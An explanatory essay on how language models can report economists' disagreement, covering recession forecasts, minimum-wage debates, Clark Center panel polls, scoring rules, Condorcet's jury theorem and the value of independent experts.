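# How Language Models Should Report Expert Disagreement in Economics and Policy

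## What is a model being asked when someone asks what economists think?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to answer questions. People now ask these programs many of the questions they used to ask a newspaper columnist or a well-read friend, including economic ones such as whether a recession is coming, whether tariffs raise prices, and whether a minimum wage costs jobs. Economists often disagree about the answers, so a model has to summarize the disagreement in a few sentences. Several summaries can be defensible and still leave the user with quite different impressions.

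Suppose the owner of a small café asks a model in December 2026, "My state may raise its minimum wage next year. Do economists think that's a good idea, with a recession coming?" The answer has to address whether a recession is coming, whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and whether the state should raise it. Economists know more about some of these questions than others, and they disagree about each for different reasons.

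### The forecast, the causal claim and the recommendation

The owner takes the recession for granted, perhaps because of a headline. On 18 November, Pringle (2026) reported in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, an article for Fortune, that the consultancy Oxford Economics predicted a "deep and painful" recession. A day earlier, the economist Chinn (2026) had written in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* that a quarterly poll of forecasters showed continued growth and little chance of a decline. The two need not conflict, since an economy can build up weaknesses for years while it grows. But an owner who saw only the headline would think economists expect a recession.

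Whether a recession will start next year is a forecasting question. Forecasters say that such a question "resolves", because the event either happens by a certain date or doesn't, and someone records the outcome. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides whether there was a recession. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee looks for a marked fall in activity that reaches most of the economy and lasts longer than a few months, though a very deep fall can count even if it is short, as in early 2020. Journalists often use a simpler test, two consecutive quarters of falling output. The two tests can give different results. The NBER counts a recession in 2001, for example, although output did not fall for two quarters in a row.

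The form of a forecast matters as well as its wording. In the Wall Street Journal's regular poll of economists for January 2026, according to Econbrowser's *WSJ Economic Survey*, only two of 74 respondents predicted consecutive quarters of decline, yet respondents on average put the probability of a recession within twelve months at 27 per cent. These answers are consistent because an economist can think growth is the most likely path and still put the risk of recession at one in four. A model that reported only the count of two in 74 would make the risk sound negligible. The Kent Clark Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school, avoids part of the problem by asking macroeconomists for probabilities and naming the NBER committee in the question.

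Even a well-worded recession forecast can take a long time to resolve. For the six recessions since 1980, the committee announced the start four to twelve months after it occurred. It announced the downturn that began in December 2007 on 1 December 2008. A forecast for 2027 could therefore remain unresolved well into 2028.

The claim that a higher minimum wage reduces employment is causal, and it may never be settled. It compares a state after a rise with the same state, in the same year, without one, and only one of those will exist. Economists therefore look for a substitute for the missing case, such as a neighbouring state that didn't change its minimum wage. Their results depend on how good the substitute is, how large the rise was, how long after the rise they measure its effects, and whether they count jobs or hours. Two careful studies can disagree for years, and no committee decides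 which is right.

Political outlook can affect such claims, though perhaps less often than newspaper arguments suggest. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) took 10,490 causal findings from economics and asked four language models which direction of effect a supporter of government intervention would expect, and which a supporter of free markets would expect. The models were not shown the direction that the original researchers had found. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, or about one in ten. Because the expectations came from models, although two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126, the figure is an estimate of how often supporters of the two views would expect opposite effects, not a measure of how often economists disagree.

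An answer to whether the state *should* raise the wage is a recommendation. Two economists could agree exactly on how many jobs an increase would eliminate and how much it would raise pay for everyone who kept theirs, and still disagree about whether to do it, because one cares more about the people who lose work and the other about the people who gain income.

Polls of economists often put forecasts and recommendations side by side. NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) polled 151 members of the National Association for Business Economics in September. Forty-five per cent expected inflation to stay above the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target until at least the second half of 2028. Asked about the government's top fiscal priority, 52 per cent chose cutting the deficit and debt, 34 per cent longer-term growth and 8 per cent income inequality. Official statistics will show whether the inflation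 forecast was right, but not which fiscal priority was. "Economists think" could introduce either result, so a reader cannot tell from the phrase alone whether it refers to a forecast or a recommendation.

### Why people call economics soft

The colloquial label "soft science", which some people mean as an insult, has some truth when applied to economics. Economists can seldom run controlled experiments on the questions people most want answered. They cannot, for example, randomly assign recessions to countries. Astronomers cannot experiment on stars either, but firms and workers, unlike stars, change their behaviour in response to published predictions. New laws, technologies and wars also change the conditions people live under, so a relationship that economists measured carefully in one decade may no longer hold in the next.

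According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003), most economists believe that they can separate facts from values reasonably well, and that their job is to find means to ends that others have chosen. The entry gives several reasons to doubt this. Policy makers state their goals incompletely, and economists have to fill in the rest. Much economic theory starts from an account of how a rational person *ought* to choose. Some economists work as commentators whose pay depends on reaching the conclusion their employer wants.

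These doubts apply to the café owner's three questions to different degrees. A forecaster who lets hopes or an employer influence the number loses credibility when the outcome arrives, at least if somebody is keeping track of the forecasts. That check is weaker for the causal claim and absent for the recommendation.

### Ten forecasters and three answers

Suppose a model has answers from ten forecasters who were asked for the probability of a recession next year. The panel is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and its answers are 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35, 60, 65 and 70 per cent.

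A **majority report** states the view that most of the surveyed experts hold. Seven of the ten put the chance below one half, so the model writes that most forecasters expect no recession. That sentence is short, easy to remember and true, but it would also be true if all seven had said 1 per cent or 49 per cent.

A **spread report** states how the experts' views are distributed, with shares or a range. Here the model writes that forecasts run from 10 to 70 per cent, with a median of 27.5, meaning that half the forecasters are below that figure and half above. The café owner now knows that some forecasters think a recession is more likely than not, but has more to take in and no single number to plan with.

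Real panels can be more scattered than this one. EconomicGreenfield's *The April 2026 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2026), a post on a personal blog, summarises a survey in which individual estimates ran from 1 to 85 per cent and averaged 33 per cent. A spread report can also give the share of respondents who chose each answer. When NABE asked in February 2026 when the next recession would start, 34 per cent of respondents said that it had already begun or would begin by the middle of 2027, 45 per cent said later, and 22 per cent did not know or had no opinion. No answer won a majority, so a model could not give a majority report on that question.

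The unweighted average of the ten invented forecasts is 35 per cent, which is above the median because the three pessimists' forecasts of 60, 65 and 70 raise it. Whether those three should get more or less than equal weight depends on how good they are at forecasting.

A **track-record-weighted report** gives more weight to experts whose past forecasts were more accurate. Suppose the three pessimists have the better record and the model counts each of them twice. The other seven experts' figures add up to 155 and the pessimists' to 195, so the weighted average is (155 + 2 × 195) ÷ (7 + 2 × 3), or 545 ÷ 13, which is about 42 per cent. The factor of two is arbitrary, and deriving a defensible one from past data is a separate statistical problem.

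The weights can distort a headline. With double weight, the pessimists have six votes against seven, so "most expect no recession" still holds. With triple weight, they have nine against seven and the majority expects a recession, although the weighted average has risen only to 46 per cent. A model that weights its experts and then counts votes could therefore report that most expect a recession when its own average puts the probability slightly below half.

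All of these answers describe the same ten people, but they could lead to different decisions. An owner might sign a lease on a second shop after reading that most forecasters expect no recession, but wait until spring after reading "about 42 per cent".

A model also cannot use every rule on every question. Weighting experts by track record requires questions that have resolved, as many forecasting questions do. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, the poll that Chinn was summarising, began in 1968. The bank publishes its means, its medians, a measure of dispersion and every individual forecast under an identification number, so anyone can check a forecaster's record over the years without knowing the name. Nothing comparable exists for the effects of minimum wages, where an economist's past claims are mostly still in dispute. On whether to raise the minimum wage,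 it is unclear what having been right before would mean. A model can still report how many economists support a recommendation, or describe the spread of views, but it should explain that those views reflect values as well as evidence.

### Calibration, the Brier score and the training cutoff

We can say that a forecaster has a better record only if someone has measured it. One measure is **calibration**, the match between a speaker's stated confidence and how often they turn out to be right. A forecaster is well calibrated at 30 per cent if, of all the events they gave that probability, about three in ten happened. The same test works for a language model's answers when their stated confidence is 90 per cent.

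No single forecast can pass or fail this test. A recession doesn't refute a forecast of 30 per cent, just as rain doesn't refute a 30 per cent chance of rain. Recessions are also rare. The NBER committee has dated six since 1980, so a forecaster's record would have to rest largely on outcomes that can be checked more often, such as quarterly growth or inflation. Calibration is also not enough. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of recessions every January may be perfectly calibrated without telling the café owner anything about the year ahead.

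The **Brier score**, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both calibration and informativeness. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 35 per cent forecast of a recession scores (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225 if the recession comes and 0.35² = 0.1225 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 35 per cent should expect a score of 0.35 × 0.4225 + 0.65 × 0.1225, or about 0.23. Rounding the forecast down to "no" would score 0 if no recession came and 1, the worst possible score, if it did, for an expected score of 0.35.

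In general, forecasters can expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A user who hears the majority report "most expect no recession" and takes it for a plain "no" discards information that would have improved their expected score.

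A model's training data also contains nothing after a certain date, called the **training cutoff**, whereas a columnist can read the morning paper. In economics, a few months can matter a good deal. The average recession probability in the Wall Street Journal's surveys was 33 per cent in October 2025, 27 per cent in January 2026 and 33 per cent again in April, after war had broken out in Iran. Financial News (2026) reported that it had fallen to 25 per cent by July, the lowest since early 2025.

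Opinions on policy can change even faster. In February 2026, 80 per cent of the business economists in NABE's survey called monetary policy "about right". By September, 42 per cent did, and the share who thought it too stimulative had risen from 11 to 49 per cent. A model with a training cutoff that spring, answering from memory in December, would report a consensus that no longer existed, though it might give the February figure and its source correctly. Many models could find the newer survey by searching the web, but the user cannot tell whether a model searched unless the answer gives the poll's date.

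### One habit, very many readers

A widely used model reports economists' views in the same way to everyone who asks, so its errors are repeated across all its users. A columnist who always writes "economists expect" and never mentions the dissenters also misleads some readers, but those readers see other columnists with other habits, and some of the errors cancel. If the model tends to give only the majority view, many users won't hear about the three pessimists, and if the pessimists are right, many café owners will make the same mistake in the same month. Forecasts can also affect the economy, since owners who all put off hiring because they read "42 per cent" in a model's answer make a recession slightly more likely.

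Scale also lets developers test and correct a model in a way that nobody can with a columnist. A developer can ask a model the same thousand questions, score the answers as outcomes arrive, and change how it answers for every user at once.

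## How much do economists and policy scholars agree?

On many policy questions, prominent American economists agree more than a newspaper debate between two of them would suggest. On others, a large share say they don't know, and on a few, they take opposite sides. A model needs data to tell these cases apart, and that data comes mostly from polls. Polls differ in their respondents and answer options, which can change the result.

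### The Clark Center panels

Journalists often cite the polls of the Kent Clark Center, which regularly puts policy statements to more than 80 economists on a US and a European panel, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*. The US panel began in 2011 as the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM) panel, and some research still uses that name. Gordon and Dahl (2013) report in *Views among Economists* that the US panel's organisers gave seven leading economics departments equal numbers of seats and chose members of different ages and political persuasions.

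Each panellist picks one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" through "uncertain" to "strongly agree", and rates their confidence in it from 1 to 10. They can also choose "no opinion" or not answer. The Center publishes each answer's share, both unweighted and weighted by confidence.

The Clark Center's *Housing in New York*, a poll of the US panel from around the end of 2025, found near-unanimous agreement with one statement, that loosening land-use rules and other constraints on construction would substantially boost private housing investment in the city over ten years. Reporting only the majority view on this statement would leave out very little. Of the 45 panellists, 14 strongly agreed, 25 agreed, one was uncertain, one disagreed and four did not answer. Agreement was 95 per cent among those who voted and 87 per cent across the whole panel. The one who disagreed, David Autor of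 MIT, gave a confidence of 1. Weighted by confidence, agreement rises to 98 per cent.

Experts were much more divided on retaliation against tariffs. The Clark Center (2025) asked its European panel whether countries that face higher tariffs on their exports would be measurably better off if they responded with targeted tariffs of their own. Of 46 panellists, one strongly agreed, 13 agreed, 12 were uncertain and nine disagreed. One had no opinion and ten did not answer. The **modal vote**, or most common answer, was "agree", one vote ahead of "uncertain". A model could truthfully write either that "agree" was the most common answer or that most of those who voted did not agree.

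Some of the division may come from how panellists read the statement. Lubos Pastor of Chicago Booth commented that retaliation hurts a country's own consumers but keeps its threats credible, so the short-run and long-run effects differ. A panellist thinking about next year could disagree with the statement while one thinking about the next decade agreed, even if both had the same view of how tariffs work.

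Weighting by confidence makes this panel look more polarised, with 45 per cent agreeing, 34 per cent disagreeing and 22 per cent uncertain, because those who voted "uncertain" tended to be less confident. Weighting can also change which answer is most common. The Clark Center (2025) asked its US panel whether doubling tariffs on Chinese components for solar manufacturing would substantially boost employment in the domestic clean-technology sector. "Uncertain" led "disagree" by 38 per cent to 36 in the unweighted count, but "disagree" led by 43 to 32 in the weighted count. An answer that quotes such a poll should therefore specify whether the figures are weighted.

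The standard deviation of the votes, or how far they typically lie from their average, measures how divided the panel is. If agreement of either strength counts as 1, uncertainty as 0 and disagreement as −1, the standard deviation is 0 when everyone votes alike and 1 when half the panel agrees and half disagrees. It is about 0.34 for the New York statement and 0.80 for the one on retaliation. A **contested question** is one with a high standard deviation.

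Economists can be uncertain about a question without disagreeing much. In May 2026 the US panel considered whether artificial intelligence would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, 9 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed, according to the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026). The standard deviation is about 0.56, compared with 0.88 for the retaliation question weighted the same way. Most of the panel gave the same answer, that they were uncertain, so "Economists are split on whether AI will cause unemployment" would be a poor summary.

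### Do economists fall into camps?

Gordon and Dahl examined the US panel's answers to 80 questions, up to October 2012, to see whether economists split into free-market and pro-intervention camps, the two sides that news programmes often pair. Only 6 per cent of answers opposed the consensus, and on 32 of the questions none did.

The 6 per cent figure depends on a generous definition of consensus, in which an "uncertain" vote never counted as opposition. When the panel considered whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least 1 per cent in 2012, 54 per cent disagreed to some degree and 41 per cent were uncertain. Gordon and Dahl classed that as consensus because nobody agreed that the policies would do so. Under a stricter definition, based on whether people gave the same answer, 30 per cent of votes differed from the most common answer to the question.

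Gordon and Dahl's evidence against camps is stronger, because it concerns whether the same people dissent together. Pairs of economists who taught in the same department or had doctorates from the same university were no more likely to agree than other pairs. Gordon and Dahl also searched for clusters of panellists who voted alike, and found three or four unusual individuals but no sizeable groups. For questions where distribution or market failure might matter, they identified the answer a free-market "Chicago" economist would give, and found no sign that some panellists gave it more consistently than others.

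The amount of research on a question mattered more. On questions with a large academic literature, panelists were 25 percentage points less likely to vote "uncertain" than on questions with none, and 8 points less likely to vote against the consensus. The panel divided most evenly on whether cheaper natural gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports of manufactured goods, a question with little research and no obvious party line.

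*An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, challenged Gordon and Dahl by citing a survey of economics professors in which 49.3 per cent opposed raising the minimum wage. The average answers of Democratic and Republican voters often differed a good deal. A second Bet On It post, *Me on Economists' Ideological Divide*, argued that economists agree remarkably well when compared with the general public but much less well when compared with one another.

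Later data from the panel also shows a political pattern. Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, applied principal components analysis to 241 questions that the panel answered up to May 2018, to find the single scale along which the economists' answers differed most. The scale ran from support for free markets to support for government intervention, and questions on the minimum wage and the bailout of American car makers were among those most closely tied to it. Economists with posts in Democratic administrations or allied think tanks all fell on one side, and those with Republican ties on the other. Among the 29 economists who answered both earlier and later questions, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85, so the scale is unlikely to be an accident of which questions were asked.

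The two studies conflict less than they seem to. People can differ along a scale without clustering at its ends, and this scale explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in answers to the earlier questions and 9 per cent for the later ones. Gordon and Dahl's test of "Chicago" answers is harder to reconcile with the scale, but they had a third as many questions as the other study and classified the answers by their own judgement.

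Kozlowski and Van Gunten mainly studied how confident economists say they are. Confidence mostly varied as one would hope, with panellists reporting less on questions that divided the panel and about 0.9 points more, on a ten-point scale, on questions in their own field. The exceptions were questions close to the old argument about markets and government, including those on the minimum wage, interest rates, the car bailout, the Obama-era stimulus and breaking up the largest banks. On the 20% of questions most closely tied to that argument, the most ideological 20% of economists reported confidence 1.2 points higher, on average, than the least ideological 20%. "Ideological" here means only that a person's votes consistently lined up with one side. The effect appeared among both free-market and interventionist economists, but not on topics far from the dispute.

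The study compares economists' confidence with the panel's disagreement, not with later outcomes, so it doesn't prove that the more confident economists were wrong. It is still a reason not to rely on the confidence-weighted shares for topics such as the minimum wage, where the weighting gives extra influence to the economists whose votes are most predictable from their politics.

### Do they disagree about facts or about values?

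A panel drawn mostly from elite departments may not reflect the profession. Surveys of members of the American Economic Association, the main body of economists in the United States, reach a much wider group. These surveys have repeated many of the same propositions over several decades, so researchers can track how opinion changes. In *Consensus among Economists 2020*, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez found more agreement than in earlier rounds, particularly on using government spending and taxes to steady the economy, on income inequality and on climate change.

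Those surveys offer "agree", "agree with provisos" and "disagree". An economist who would vote "uncertain" on the Clark Center panel might well choose "agree with provisos" here, so a model shouldn't directly compare percentages from the two sources.

Neither source shows *why* economists disagree about a policy. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) tried to find out in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*. They asked specialists in labour and public economics for their views on policy proposals and their best numerical estimates of relevant effects (such as how strongly employment responds to the minimum wage), and asked about their values (such as how far society should trade efficiency for equality). The specialists' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates, although the estimates varied widely.

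Values and estimates may not be fully separate, though. Kozlowski and Van Gunten cite Jelveh and colleagues (2018), who analyzed economists' publications and found that political leaning predicted the size of the effects they estimated, including effects relevant to the minimum wage and top tax rates. The correlation cannot show whether economists' political views influenced their findings or resulted from them.

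### A current case: the economic effects of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* separates two possible sources of disagreement: how fast AI will advance and what a given advance would do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Institute and its academic partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public. The economists included people who study AI or technological change, Nobel laureates and members of the Clark Center's US panel.

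Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days and run laboratories with some human help. In the rapid one, it outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 per cent chance and the rapid one 14 per cent. The groups hardly differed in the combined probability they gave these two scenarios: 61 per cent for economists, 62 for the AI specialists, 59 for the public and 55 for the accurate forecasters. AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed, and the same people might give different probabilities now.

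The respondents then forecast the economy, first under their own beliefs about AI and then assuming rapid progress. The median economist expected American output to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in 2050 under their own beliefs and by 3.5 per cent under rapid progress. The Institute calculated that the faster rate would make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than the slower rate would.

Even someone who knew that AI would advance rapidly would remain very unsure what it would do to jobs and output. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 per cent in 2025. According to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, an article for human-resources managers, the economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2 per cent under slow progress, 57.0 under moderate progress and 55.0 under rapid progress. The slow and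 rapid medians differ by about four points, but within the rapid scenario alone, the economists' 80 per cent range ran from 45.5 to 61 per cent, which is almost four times as wide as that difference. The range for economic growth in 2050 was 1 to 7 per cent a year.

These ranges measure the forecasters' uncertainty, though they are easy to mistake for disagreement. The Institute defines an 80 per cent range as one that forecasters think has an 80 per cent chance of containing the true result. If all 69 economists had given a range of 1 to 7 per cent, they would have agreed completely while being very unsure. Measuring disagreement within a scenario requires the spread of the economists' individual central forecasts, which the Institute's summary does not report. A model should present "1 to 7 per cent" as uncertainty, and should not write that some economists expect 1 per cent and others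 7.

The survey's policy questions show disagreement directly. Economists broadly supported retraining workers, with 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against. They were almost evenly split on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, with 37 per cent in favour and 38 per cent against. Only 14 per cent supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57 per cent of the public, so economists can be fairly united on a policy and still far from public opinion.

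Early evidence may explain some of the doubt about jobs. The full working paper, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), contrasts two studies of young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a sizeable fall in their employment after generative AI spread. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found similar falls in Denmark, but these were not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted the technology, so something else may have caused them.

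### How far the polls can be trusted

Economists with nearly the same opinion can vote differently because they read a statement slightly differently. In the New York poll, the panel also considered whether a four-year rent freeze would substantially improve the *availability* of affordable housing. Judith Chevalier of Yale thought a freeze might help existing renters but could not see how it would improve availability, and voted "disagree" with a confidence of 9. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley also expected existing renters to gain and availability to fall for people looking for a home, but voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 7.

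The Clark Center tries to limit such problems by sending panellists draft questions so they can point out unclear wording. Since September 2022 it has also used only two words for the size of an effect. "Substantial" means large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, and "measurable" means the direction is clear even if experts might differ over whether the effect is substantial. A model that drops these words can change the finding. Darrell Duffie of Stanford, the only panellist to vote "uncertain" on New York's building rules, expected investment to rise but did not know whether the rise would be substantial, so he might have agreed with a statement that left that word out.

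Panellists also make mistakes. In one poll, 94 per cent agreed that more presidential influence over monetary policy would make it substantially worse. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, noticed that one panellist who disagreed had written a comment supporting the statement. Correcting that vote would have raised agreement above 96 per cent. The error made little difference in that poll, but a similar one could have changed the most common answer on retaliatory tariffs, where a single vote decided the result.

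The choice of questions also affects the level of agreement. Kozlowski and Van Gunten note that the organisers seem to have included some questions, such as those on basic economic theory, to show that economists agree. Average agreement across all the polls is therefore a poor guide to how often economists agree on the policy questions people ask a model.

A missing answer is harder to interpret. The ten European panellists who did not answer the question on retaliation also skipped the poll's other two questions, which suggests that they were busy or away. Gordon and Dahl reached a similar conclusion about the US panel, where failing to answer was not significantly related to the kind of question. They found that "no opinion" answers followed much the same pattern as "uncertain" ones and combined the two. Kozlowski and Van Gunten left "no opinion" out, so researchers who use the same polls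 can report different shares.

Many panellists also vote on subjects outside their field. In 2026 the US panel considered New York's plan for city-owned grocery stores with prices 30 per cent lower. The Clark Center's *Cheap Groceries?* reported that more than 85 per cent, weighted by confidence, agreed that taxpayers would fund the vast majority of the discount. In the Clark Center's record of comments, Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton wrote, "I haven't looked at the numbers." On a second statement, which compared the stores with a programme like SNAP, the federal food benefit, Duffie admitted being unfamiliar with SNAP's effectiveness. The Clark Center's voting record for another panellist, *Chad Syverson*, includes an "agree" on the finances of private firms, with a confidence of 3 and a comment that Syverson would "defer strongly" to colleagues in accounting.

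The voting data suggests that the polls reflect specialist opinion better than these comments might imply. Gordon and Dahl found that specialists in a question's field were somewhat less likely to be uncertain, but no more likely to reject the consensus. On the questions they studied, a poll of specialists alone would probably have favored the same answers as the full panel, with fewer people undecided. That may not hold for narrower topics, on which the panel might include few or no specialists.

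Economists elsewhere may also see a question differently. Heil, Höslinger and colleagues found in *What Do Economists Think About Tariffs?* that the tariffs experts recommended varied widely across European countries. Experts in the European Union also expected tariffs on American imports to be about five percentage points higher than they recommended. A model that reported the expected tariff as the one European economists favour would get the result wrong, even if it quoted the figure correctly.

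Outside economics, the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project, based at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, has polled international relations scholars for about two decades. It tries to reach every such scholar at American colleges and universities rather than a small panel, and some rounds include other countries. It asks about foreign policy and likely conflicts, as well as respondents' research areas and theoretical outlooks, so researchers can check whether specialists on a region answer differently from their colleagues. However, the scholars who reply may differ from those who don't.

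## How reliable is the majority view?

A poll can show that most economists hold a view, but the café owner also needs to know how likely that view is to be right. The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785.

### Condorcet's theorem

If three experts each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, a little more often than any one of them. That is the sum of the chance that all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6 per cent) and the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent). With 41 experts, about the size of a Clark Center panel, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows.

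If each expert is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority view among 41 experts is right about 10 per cent of the time, so adding experts makes the majority view less reliable.

Condorcet assumed that each voter is right more often than not and that the voters' errors are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that these assumptions are hard to defend together. Experts who study the same evidence tend to be right or wrong together, depending on whether that evidence is misleading. Independence becomes plausible again for a single question with its evidence held fixed, but if that evidence is misleading, each expert is probably wrong.

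Suppose we change the example so that the data point to the right answer on three-quarters of the questions and to the wrong answer on the rest. Each expert is right 70 per cent of the time on the first group and 30 per cent of the time on the second, which is still 60 per cent overall. The majority of 41, however, is almost always right when the data are good and almost always wrong when they mislead, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time instead of 90. A panel of ten thousand would also be right about 75 per cent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a general version of this result, in which larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones but their reliability levels off below certainty.

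Copying can do similar damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe 1989 work by Boland and co-authors on groups in which each member follows an opinion leader with a fixed probability. If members would be right 60 per cent of the time on their own, even a huge group can reach the wrong answer once the probability of following the leader exceeds one in six, because enough members then follow a mistaken leader to give the wrong side a majority.

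### What shared errors do to an average

Many economic surveys collect numbers rather than votes. Suppose that *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If everyone has equal weight, the variance of the average forecast's error, as a share of one forecaster's, is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*

Averaging the forecasts of 41 forecasters with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent, of a single forecaster's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.5 + 0.5/41, or about 51 per cent, so the panel is about as accurate as two forecasters with unrelated errors, whose average would have 50 per cent. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, then falls by only 28 per cent, and adding more forecasters can't improve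 that by much.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption, but forecasters are likely to err together because they start from the same official statistics, often use similar models and read one another's forecasts. If they also share a constant bias, such as always overestimating growth, averaging their forecasts doesn't reduce it.

### When should numbers sway a novice?

The café owner can count economists but can't easily tell how independent they are. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice in that position should side with the larger camp. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing when a thousand followers repeat it.

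Goldman compares how likely experts are to accept a claim if it is true with how likely they are to accept it if it is false. Suppose expert X would accept a true claim 60 per cent of the time and a false one 40 per cent. The ratio is 1.5, so a novice who started at even odds should move to 60 per cent on hearing that X accepts the claim. If Y is equally reliable and agrees after working independently, the ratios multiply to 2.25 and the novice should move to about 69 per cent. Y's agreement should raise the novice's confidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y follows X 80 per cent of the time in both cases, the ratio is multiplied by 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the novice should stay at 60 per cent.

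An expert can judge a claim independently of another expert by using separate data, or by checking the other's reasoning and being ready to reject it. Scientists criticise one another's work, so Goldman allowed that a novice might reasonably trust a near-unanimous field. In a closer split, though, a smaller camp can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other.

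In *When experts disagree*, Coady agreed that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but replied that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey (2013) also objected to ignoring dependent opinions. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, but only after considering whether Beth is good at logic. An onlooker can then learn something about Beth's reliability from Chad's answer, even though Chad did none of the logic. Goldman's condition seems to allow for this case, since someone who checks a source before copying it is more likely to copy a good one.

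Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, uses an example to defend discounting opinions that depend on one another. Suppose one person tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of others do it from their strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the methods disagree about a chicken, the millions deserve no more trust than the one person, because anyone who knows what one of the millions concluded can predict what the rest will say. Forty economists who run the same kind of model on the same statistics are in much the same position as the millions.

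Independence doesn't guarantee reliability either. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) examines a formal proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is a better sign of truth. The proof assumes that autonomous and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. If they are equally likely to agree on it when it is false, the conclusion reverses. Wright argues that independence is valuable because people with different skills and knowledge can find different faults in a hypothesis. Ten identical experts working separately would be more like one expert checking the same evidence ten times.

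Gordon and Dahl found that Clark Center panelists who work or studied at the same university agree with each other no more than other panelists do. This offers some reassurance that panelists don't seem to be copying a leader's views, but it can't rule out a mistake that nearly all economists share, because such a mistake would affect panelists from different universities just as much.

### The record on recessions

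Forecasts offer a more direct test because they can be compared with what happened. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They examined the average of private forecasters' predictions, which economists call the consensus, and the forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or about 12 per cent.

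| When the forecast was made | Recessions missed by the consensus (of 153) | Recessions missed by the IMF (of 153) | False alarms from the consensus (of 1,153) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 72 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 40 | 33 |

The consensus in April of the year before predicted only five of the 153 recessions. It gave the correct sign for growth in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases, or 88 per cent, but predicting growth for every country in every year would have been right 1,153 times. Saying that "the consensus is right 88 per cent of the time" would therefore be true but wouldn't help someone worried about a recession.

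The test is a little harsh, because forecasters can predict growth and still see a sizeable risk of recession. Between April and October of the year before a recession, they lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but the October forecasts were still too high by 4.8 percentage points on average. A downward revision may therefore be a better warning than the forecast itself, although forecasters also lowered their predictions in ordinary years, more slowly.

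The IMF's forecasts also added little to those of private forecasters. The two sets were almost identical and missed nearly the same number of recessions, so a user who saw both predict growth had little more reason for confidence than if they had seen only one.

An and colleagues considered whether forecasters lacked information or lacked incentives, since being wrong alone may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than being right alone would help it. Forecasters also missed strong booms, by about 1.5 percentage points even in December of the boom year. An and colleagues take this as some support for a lack of information, perhaps because economic models rarely generate large swings. The misses would also be consistent with a reluctance to react to news, good or bad.

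### Slow revisions, and inflation in 2021

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) tested whether average forecasts adjust too slowly, and found that when the average forecast rose, it had usually not risen enough. If forecasters as a group had used new information fully, the size of their latest revision would not have helped predict their remaining error. The average can move too little even if every forecaster reacts promptly to the news they see, because each sees only some of it. Bordalo and colleagues (2020) later found that individuals typically overreact to news even though the consensus underreacts.

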